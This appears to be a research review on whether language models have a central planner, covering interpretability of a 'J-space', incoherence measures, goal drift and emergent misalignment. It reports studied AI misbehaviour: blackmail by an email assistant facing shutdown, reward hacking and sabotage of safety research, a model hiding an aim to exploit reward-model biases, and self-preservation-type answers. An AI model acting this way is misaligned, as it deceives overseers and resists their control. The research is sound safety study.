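For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing out any steps. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the ranking about 71% of the way through the layers. The next intermediate result, 42, reached the top about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Altering the model's representation of 21 or 42 changed its answer only when done at about the depth where the lens had shown that number.

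Each token has its own direction in a layer's activity, and the J-space consists of activity that combines only a few of these directions, usually up to 25. Its contents are meaningful from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mostly show the next token. The lens misses or garbles concepts that take more than one token to write. For example, when a question depended on photosynthesis, the lens showed only "phot".

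### One edit, several answers

To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each concept's direction an activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest alone. If the columns of *V* are the two directions, $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse and σ exchanges two numbers, the edited activation is

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big), \qquad c = V^\dagger h .$$

In a hypothetical example, an activation with 3 units of "France" and 0.2 of "China" would end up with 0.2 of "France" and 3 of "China".

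When the researchers made this swap while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered separate questions about France, the model gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese and the continent as Asia. If Claude stores the country separately for each type of question, those copies must share a format for the same edit to work on all of them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, goes too far when it argues that the edit could have changed no more than one answer if Claude had stored separate copies. The researchers applied the swap at every token and across a band of layers, so it could have reached several copies.

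The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each. The swap produced the right new answer on 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, the swap worked on 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with number words. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, concludes that the model reuses these concepts but they don't perfectly control its answers. Most failures involved concepts only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

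The J-space also influences the model's answers far more than its size would suggest. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split its representation of each item into a part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside. When they swapped the inside part for another item's, that item was among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part, even with edits of equal size.

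Questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", gave similar results. Swapping the part of the intermediate concept inside the J-space redirected the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the part outside. When the researchers held the concept's J-space activity fixed, the 28% fell to 6%, so most of the outside part's effect also passed through the J-space.

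About 25 directions are active at once, and together they explain at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activity, after subtracting what random directions would explain. As *J-Space* points out, this doesn't mean they take up 10% of the network's dimensions or hold 10% of its information.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, considered a simpler explanation for the swaps. "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for Frenchness, so editing one would also edit the other. If so, swapping the country and swapping its capital should work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of answers, which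 is good evidence against this explanation.

Nanda also replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. But on some prompts, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer worked about equally well, so the simpler explanation is harder to rule out for those prompts.

### What fails without the J-space

If many tasks depend on the J-space, suppressing it should impair all of them. At each token, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to say next, to avoid directly blocking its answers. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero, while most predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

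They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. It did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. On analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets, it fell well below the normal performance of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, probably because it could read its intermediate results from the text. Much of an agent's planning may similarly happen in text, where it depends less on the J-space.

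An experiment on eight foreign-language passages shows more precisely which tasks use the J-space. When "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 said that a Spanish passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence had been inserted. The model used information about the passage's language in all four tasks, but only the first two depended on the copy in the J-space.

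Different tasks also compete somewhat for room in the J-space. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. When one of the two extra tasks occupied the J-space at a token, the other was also there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired separate prompts. The answer to the sum appeared somewhere in the J-space on 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only extra task. Two concepts that required no calculation shared tokens about as often as expected by chance. This is consistent with different tasks drawing on a common resource, though the interference was modest.

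In their part of the commentary, Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space a landmark for consciousness research. They had suggested testing whether it helps a model connect events separated by a delay. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made it harder for Claude to predict the last word of a sequence from the first when other words came between them, but not when the two were adjacent. This may be relevant to agents, since long tasks often require a model to use information from much earlier, but the test used only simple word sequences.

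Damage to the J-space therefore impairs many unrelated tasks. One would expect this if the J-space acted as a central planner, but also if many separate mechanisms used it to exchange information and none of them controlled the others. Also, none of the 14 tasks required the model to choose a series of actions in an environment.

### A shared format without a central planner

Some of the J-space's contents concern future or alternative actions. It can hold the rhyme a model is writing towards, and swapping that rhyme changes the words the model writes before it. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 saw a record of choices between A and B, learned that the latest result had made it happy or sad, and had to decide whether to repeat its last choice. The J-space contained words such as "repeat" or "switch", and swapping one for the other reversed the decision. However, a model can make this decision with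 a simple rule, repeating a choice after a good result and switching after a bad one, without predicting what either choice would lead to.

The J-space can also affect decisions in agentic tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a test in which an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Early on, the J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed such words from the J-space, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. A judgement about the whole situation therefore influenced what the model did. Such a judgement could inform a plan, but the experiment doesn't show how the model made its choice.

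The lens is poorly suited to finding plans because it produces an unordered list of words. If an agent has to open a file, edit it and then run a test, a readout might show "open", "edit" and "test" without showing their order or which results the model expects. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-space may have structure that the lens can't read. To identify a planner there, researchers would need to show that the model represents alternative sequences of actions and compares their consequences.

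It is also uncertain whether the J-space is a single system. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and two other researchers who study AI consciousness, also writing in the commentary, distinguish a set of widely accessible representations from a unified stream, in which the current contents influence what enters next and shared mechanisms carry them onward. They think there is strong evidence for the set and suggestive evidence for the stream. They point out that the lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so the wide influence of these directions is less surprising than it seems. The lens might select representations for both arithmetic and creative writing even if the two have little to do with each other.

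The best evidence for shared mechanisms comes from an experiment on attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that most strongly and faithfully copy J-space directions. Sonnet 4.5 then reported a concept that the researchers had injected into its activity on 9% of trials instead of 54%. Its most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads. Butlin and colleagues find this inconclusive because the heads' scores are averages, so each head might carry only some of the J-space's contents.

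A shared format also fits the earlier evidence for separate local planners. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for planning couplets, but both could write the chosen word in the same format. Nanda gives a reason to expect a shared format. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", the text doesn't yet determine which facts about him will be needed, so the model looks up several, including basketball, for later use. If basketball is always represented the same way, many circuits can use the result. A common format reduces the translation needed between circuits, much as Redgrave and colleagues' central switch reduces wiring, and this would also benefit a model that only predicts text.

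### Before and after post-training

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to a post-trained Claude model and its base model. In one prompt, a user says they took Tylenol, a painkiller, and "all my pain is gone". The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is normal, or 8,000 mg, which is dangerous. At the word "is", the post-trained model's J-space contained "safe" and "safely" for the lower dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. The base model's J-space contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

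They looked for the same pattern in nine prompts where the user mentions a recent death while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. Words such as "sorry", "grief" and "sympathy" were at the top of the readouts in both models while the models wrote their replies. These words were also more prominent in the post-trained model than in the base model while reading the user's message. Ten prompts about unnoticed hazards gave a similar result. In seven more prompts, the user asked the model to think of something and not reveal it yet. The post-trained model's eventual answer was usually at or near the top of the J-space as it read the request, while the base model's usually was not.

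Post-training therefore seems to make the model prepare its response earlier. This could make its behaviour more coherent, but the cause may have little to do with acting. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that because a post-trained model no longer has to predict the user's next word, as a base model does, it can use the positions in the user's message to prepare its reply. Training by imitation on the assistant's side of recorded conversations could have the same effect.

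Their test of thought suppression found a larger difference. They asked both models to copy a sentence while not thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Across 40 concepts, both models copied the sentence correctly, and the forbidden concept nearly always appeared in their J-spaces. Words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93% of trials in the post-trained model, compared with 17% in the base model, and "damn" appeared on 82%, compared with 30% in the base model. None of these words appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept.

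The post-trained model may be noticing its own failure. But Gurnee and colleagues didn't show that the failure caused these words to appear, and the instruction alone might have caused them. There was also no sign that the words helped the model suppress the thought.

A further experiment shows that an evaluation in the J-space may have little effect on behaviour. The researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected, such as keeping food cheap over improving animal welfare. "BUT" then appeared strongly in its J-space, much more than in the base model's. Sonnet 4.5 still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. A central planner's evaluations would have to influence what the model does.

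### How much the base model's results establish

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the base model has the workspace and even relies on it. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the base model has a workspace, and add that it doesn't seem to monitor itself until after post-training. The experiments on the base model support weaker conclusions than these, because they consist only of readouts.

| Property | Post-trained Claude models | Base model |
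|---|---|---|
| The lens shows relevant concepts | Yes | Yes |
| The model holds a concept in mind when asked | Yes | Yes, in readouts for 40 concepts |
| Swapping a concept changes the answer | Yes | No test reported |
| Suppressing the J-space impairs multi-step reasoning | Yes | No test reported |
| Only a limited number of concepts fit | Yes | No test reported |
| Many parts of the network read and write the same directions | Yes | No test reported |

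The readouts make it likely that prediction training creates at least the beginnings of the shared format. *J-Space* found something similar in Gemma-3-4B, an open base model with 34 layers. When the model was given the start of a sentence about what the animal that spins webs has, the lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, then shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". This is also only a readout, so the model may not use the information it shows.

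We can't tell whether post-training made the J-space more central. Swaps might work just as well in the base model, in which case post-training would mainly have changed what the J-space contains. Or they might work on fewer kinds of question, which would suggest that post-training connected previously separate mechanisms. Even then, acting would be only one possible cause, because post-training combines imitation of conversations, training on people's preferences and RL on tasks with tools.

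### Four checkpoints of a model that learned to cheat

Gurnee and colleagues come closer to separating these causes by comparing four versions of one model. MacDiarmid and colleagues had built the model to study reward hacking, which means earning reward by cheating. They first trained it on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used RL on real coding environments, where it learned to cheat. Finally, they gave it safety training based on human feedback. The four versions are one from after each stage and a baseline trained without the documents or RL.

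They used 40 ordinary coding prompts, half of which included a test the code had to pass. They made each model begin its response with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "secretly" and "hidden" were among the top ten in the J-space.

| Version | Deception-related words in the J-space |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Almost none |
| After the synthetic documents | Many |
| After RL on coding tasks | More |
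| After safety training | Fewer than after RL, but still many |

Learning to predict documents was therefore enough to put these concepts into the J-space, even on prompts that gave the model no reason to cheat. The increase after RL suggests that acting can strengthen concepts that prediction has introduced. But the experiment didn't include a model trained by RL without the documents, or one given an equal amount of further prediction training instead of RL. The increase could also reflect what the model learned to do in these environments, since RL on tasks where cheating wasn't rewarded might have weakened the same concepts.

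The comparison also measures only the contents of the J-space. A model can represent deception more strongly without planning more or using more of the same mechanisms across tasks. In all four versions, the deception-related words were absent on prompts that didn't involve code. If these words reflect a goal, it looks more like one of shard theory's context-dependent drives than a goal that governs everything the model does.

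A more general pattern appeared in another deliberately misaligned model, which Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used to score its answers, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space when users asked for recipes, asked about the model itself or asked it to multiply 17 by 23, but never in a baseline model without the hidden aim. A model can therefore represent the same objective across unrelated tasks. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test whether removing these words changed the model's answers, so the representation may not have been directing its behaviour in all of these tasks.

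They did run that kind of test after training Haiku 4.5 by imitation. They took partial recordings of the model working on tasks, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it to write a reply based on ethical principles. Later tests left out the question. In one, the model had to report on a search for software bugs in which an agent had invented a bug. The training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more common in its J-space, and removing 176 words of this kind raised the score to 0.22. Removing the same words from the original model had no effect. Imitation, without any reward for the results of the model's actions, had changed both what the J-space contained and how the model behaved on a task it hadn't practised.

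## Whether tools, memory and long tasks make behaviour more unified

If acting selects for a central planner, agents should pursue one aim more consistently as their training and their tasks get longer. Researchers can test this without looking inside a model. Finding this pattern would only weakly support the claim, because habits can also produce consistent behaviour, but failing to find it would be stronger evidence against the claim.

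### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

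Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much its individual results scatter around that average.

Suppose a program has to pass four tests. One agent writes code that fails the fourth test on every attempt. Its error is 0.25, all of it bias, so its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is zero. Another agent fails one test at random on each attempt, so its error is also 0.25. Because it passes each test 75% of the time, its squared bias is 0.25², or 0.0625, and its variance is 0.1875. Its incoherence is therefore 75%.

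In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and Qwen3. On science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Because harder tasks take longer, the team also split each model's attempts at the same task into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as successful.

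A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but an agent can't average over actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Model size had a mixed effect. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

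Model size had a clearer effect in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to copy an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The transformers learned from recorded steps, then had to generate new steps from their own previous ones. As the transformers got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it over a long sequence.

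That experiment is weak evidence about agents that learn from reward. The transformers were trained to imitate recordings, and Ross and colleagues had shown that an imitator's small mistakes lead it into situations its recordings don't cover. Some of the variance may therefore come from imitation. An agent that trains on its own attempts gets practice at recovering from its mistakes.

### What the incoherence score leaves out

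On software tests, an agent's incoherence equals its probability of passing. If it passes a test with probability *p*, its error is $1-p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so variance makes up a share *p* of the error. An agent that improves from a 50% pass rate to 90% therefore becomes more incoherent, and one that can never pass counts as perfectly coherent. The formula for the multiple-choice questions is different, but it also gives a share of the error and doesn't show how large the error is.

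In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth would be almost entirely incoherent by the paper's definition. Such a model could still be very good at pursuing goals that people don't want. RobertM adds that the small models in the optimizer experiment had a high bias because they lacked ability, so their bias is little evidence of what they were inclined to do.

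One of the paper's authors replied that a model with mostly random errors would still be safer, because any unintended goal would vary from one run to the next. If a model secretly and steadily pursued its own goal, its errors would show up as bias. The team also accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for their measure of how consistent a model's errors are across separate attempts.

The main limitation of this measure for studying central planning is that it compares separate attempts. A model with a single planner might choose a different approach in every run and follow each one through. Its results would vary a lot, so it would score as incoherent. Good planners also randomize on purpose in some situations, as poker players do when they bluff. To test for a central planner, we would need to know whether the actions within one run fit together.

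*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument can probably make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can. If that explains the result about longer reasoning, the pattern would come from the questions and would appear with any model.

The paper's idea came from an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of its authors, who argued that intelligent beings are often a "hot mess" of conflicting aims. In a survey for that essay, one group of people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* replied that something can look less coherent while being more goal-directed, because it responds less mechanically to its immediate situation. A large company,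 for example, is harder to describe with one goal than a thermostat but does far more planning.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model may fail at a long task because it can't do one of the steps or because it doesn't put its abilities to use. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these causes. Their measure compares a model's actual result with the result it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

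$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full ability}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was noisy. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would let it reach 17 cm, and it actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.75, because it gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choices. The researchers estimated each skill by testing it separately, so a model with poor skills could still get a perfect score.

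Most of the eight models tested did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

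The models ranked in a similar order on all four main tasks, and that order roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. The result mildly supports something shared across tasks, but all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and a trained preference for short answers could produce the same ranking. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, and didn't compare versions of one model before and after agentic training.

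Arghal and colleagues used a behavioural test and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated a grid described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal, so it had no trouble with a subgoal that served a larger goal. When the door was removed and the key was left, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a habit was interfering with its pursuit of the goal.

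A wrong move can also be a sensible response to a false belief. The team used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid, which showed the agent and the goal in roughly the right positions but the walls only vaguely. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. Some of those matches must be luck, since on open ground two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal. Overall, the model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better than they fit the reconstructed map (87% against 83%), so the map is at best a rough guide to what the model believed.

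### Keeping a goal over a long run

A central planner with a lasting goal should also keep that goal when other goals compete with it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report* with a simulated fund manager. A model instructed to maximize profits, for example, received news articles and investor emails urging it to care about carbon emissions. All four models drifted from their instructions to some extent. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a scaffold, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but only when the instructions were emphatic. Drift increased as models became more inclined to continue patterns in the accumulated text.

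*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. For an agent that invests all its money, the drift score is the share in the wrong stocks. Over 30 rounds of the same kind of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini scored roughly zero.

The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini play the first 30 rounds, in which it drifted, and had a newer model continue from its record. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning often recognized the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer test, where the agent had to pursue low emissions for 32 rounds before switching to profit, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered when continuing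 from GPT-4o-mini's record. The others bought the right stocks with new money but didn't sell the old ones.

These failures resemble Ortega and colleagues' self-delusion, in which an imitator treats its own past actions as if an expert had chosen them. A predictor given a record of 30 rounds of buying low-emission stocks would reasonably infer that the trader wants low emissions. An agent with its own lasting representation of the goal should treat the same record as a series of mistakes. By that standard, GPT-5.1 behaved more like a unified agent than the others, but the test doesn't show which part of its training was responsible. Obedience to instructions doesn't explain the differences between models very well. Qwen3-235B followed its original instructions more reliably than the Claude and Gemini models when a user directly contradicted those instructions, yet it still drifted.

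A model's earlier actions can also lead it to depart from its current instructions. When the researchers reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 rounds, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new one. Written reasoning gives the model a chance to reread its instructions before acting, so an agent's apparent unity may depend partly on text it has just produced.

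According to *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to compromise security or privacy. Violations tended to grow more frequent during a run. Training had apparently given these agents lasting priorities that could override a goal in the prompt. Such priorities make behaviour more uniform across tasks, but an agent could follow them without planning.

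Even longer runs bring a different kind of failure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. These meltdowns didn't clearly coincide with the model running out of room for its history. The survey also lists context compaction, in which software compresses an agent's history to save space, as one cause of drift. In that case the scaffold has dropped the goal from the history, and the model may have had no chance to keep it.

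### Training that spreads beyond its task

If one system directs all of a model's behaviour, training the model on one task should change what it does on others. Researchers have often found such changes, which could come from a new goal, a new persona or a new habit. Each should produce different behaviour. A model with a new goal would find other ways to reach it when its usual methods stopped working. A model with a new persona would act like a certain kind of character, even when that brought no reward. A new habit would depend on particular cues.

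MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward-hacking model, whose J-space contained words about deception, learned to cheat on coding tasks. They reported in 2025 that as it did so, it also became willing to help malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research, though nobody had rewarded it for either. When they trained models with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but mostly without the wider misbehaviour.

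This result fits a learned persona better than a learned goal. Both sets of models earned reward by cheating, so if training had given them a goal of scoring highly by any means, the wording of the prompt should have made little difference. A model that cheats against its developers' wishes may instead learn to act like an untrustworthy AI in general. The persona still varied by context. After safety training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

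*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar pattern. Misalignment rose when models began to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. A prompt that presented cheating as aligned behaviour again prevented most of the spread. The study also trained a model on synthetic documents to believe that cheating is compatible with being aligned. The model defended this belief even under hostile questioning, but still developed the wider misalignment. If a persona explains the spread, it must involve more than what the model says about itself.

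Training a model to imitate examples can also make behaviour spread from one task to others, even without any reward. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined models that learned to copy insecure code and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The models mastered the coding task before the wider misalignment appeared, so they didn't need to become misaligned to learn it, and stopping training early could prevent the misalignment. With GPT-4o, training at 3% of the usual learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

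The same seems to be true of recorded agent runs. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) took runs from a model that had been prompted to misbehave and removed the harmful actions. Models trained on the remaining actions still became misaligned, perhaps because of subtler patterns in which tools the original model called and in what order. They could not have learned a single habit of taking harmful actions from the filtered runs, so what they learned also looks more like a persona.

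Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models only on recordings of harmless tasks. The table compares three models before and after they learned to navigate websites by imitation.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
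| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

Some of the increase in completed harmful tasks is probably due to greater ability, since an agent that can't use a website can't misuse it. Two of the three models even refused slightly more often after training. But greater ability doesn't explain why all five models that Hahm and colleagues tested on harmful coding tasks refused less often.

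Fine-tuning seems to have removed a habit of refusing, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it gave the model a harmful goal. Before fine-tuning, every refusal by the Llama model on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model was much more likely to begin with words that started the task. When the researchers made the fine-tuned model begin its responses with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but it also completed fewer than half as many harmless ones as before. A few opening words therefore had a large effect on whether the model acted at all.

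RL that rewards correct results might be more likely to create goals. He et al. (2025) built a benchmark, InstrumentalEval, to test whether models trained this way are more inclined towards behaviour that would help with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown or copying themselves. They compared finished models, including OpenAI's o1, that differed in many ways besides RL. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, instead followed a single open reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. They gave the benchmark's 76 tasks to 16 saved versions of it and had another model judge the answers.

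| Stage of training | Answers showing such behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitation of example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of RL | 11.8% |

The first and last versions differed on 16 tasks, with the first showing the behaviour on 13 of them and the last on 3. The rate should have kept rising if RL steadily built a goal that made survival and resources useful. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, also ended RL with a lower rate than it started with.

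The fall does not rule out such a goal. Two judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at step 200, so the size of the peak is uncertain. The test also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. If later versions reasoned at greater length, some may have reached that limit before proposing anything. The benchmark scores what a model writes about an imagined situation, and a persona or a style of answering can change that without changing the model's goals. This RL rewarded correct solutions to problems that a program could check, where staying switched on or acquiring resources would rarely help. Training on long tasks in a persistent environment could have a different effect.

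In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had pursued their tasks too persistently. But an agent can persist because it has a goal or because training taught it to keep trying.

### Plans held outside the model

Tools and memory may also reduce the need for a central planner inside the model. Suppose a coding agent writes a list of ten jobs to a file, and its scaffold starts a fresh copy of the model for each job. No copy has to remember the whole plan. The list coordinates their work, so the system can be more centralized than the model inside it.

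*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as moving a burden out of the model. Without outside memory, a model has to carry unfinished work and earlier experience in its prompt. A scaffold can store them permanently, so the agent can resume after an interruption. The scaffold can also take over the job of keeping the agent on its goal. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the models that carry out the task don't change, and a separately trained agent watches them and steers them back when they drift.

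Removing these outside parts shows how much a system relies on them. *StackPlanner* (2026) has a central coordinator that directs other agents and keeps a record of the current task. Without that record, scores on four benchmarks fell by 2.7–5.7%. Removing a library of procedures from earlier tasks lowered scores more on three of the four. Both losses are modest, so the models could evidently reconstruct much of what they needed from the history of the run.

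External memory doesn't always help. *MemoryArena* (2026) found that adding it to GPT-5-mini was not consistently better than letting the model read its full history. One suggested reason is that the model queried the memory system poorly because it hadn't been trained with it. In *AsgardBench* (2026), models performing household tasks kept a short list of things to remember, such as a dirty plate they had just turned away from. The effect of removing the list varied by model.

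In *From Plan to Action*, the largest test of removing a plan, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs by programming agents. The standard scaffold includes a plan for the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and check the fix. The researchers removed, changed or repeated this plan and tracked which steps four models took.

Without the plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini because they followed much of the same procedure anyway. The drop was larger for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, even though they had often ignored parts of the plan when they had it. Without the plan, they mostly went straight from reading the code to changing it. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all the models and stopped them from wandering into irrelevant parts of the code.

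The models' fallback procedures look more like trained routines than plans made for the problem at hand. When Liu and colleagues told agents to fix the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small usually still reproduced it first. GPT-5 mini was more flexible and tended to skip the reproduction step on easy bugs but follow the full procedure on hard ones. An agent that considers whether a step is worth taking would be expected to do this, but a learned rule about difficulty would produce the same behaviour.

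A plan with a missing step could be worse than no plan, but some of the harm had little to do with planning. When the researchers removed the reproduction step, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls in the wrong format on 349 of 497 problems, and many runs ended early. Asking it to summarize its changes at the end caused the same failure on 413 problems. The plan's wording evidently helped the model use its tools correctly.

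The experiment removed only general advice about how to repair software. The agents still had to find each bug and work out how to fix it, and they could write their own plans as they went. The experiment therefore tests how much a model depends on an outside routine, and provides less evidence about whether the model contains a planner.

The effect of outside support also depends on whether the model has it during training. Long tasks should reward a model for learning to keep track of its task list internally, but less so if a scaffold already keeps the list for it. Training on written plans can also move some of this skill into the weights. Thangarajah and colleagues found that their coding model improved even without a planning turn. To measure the effect of the scaffold, researchers could train two copies of a model by RL on the same long tasks, give only one of them an outside task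 list during training, and then test both without it.
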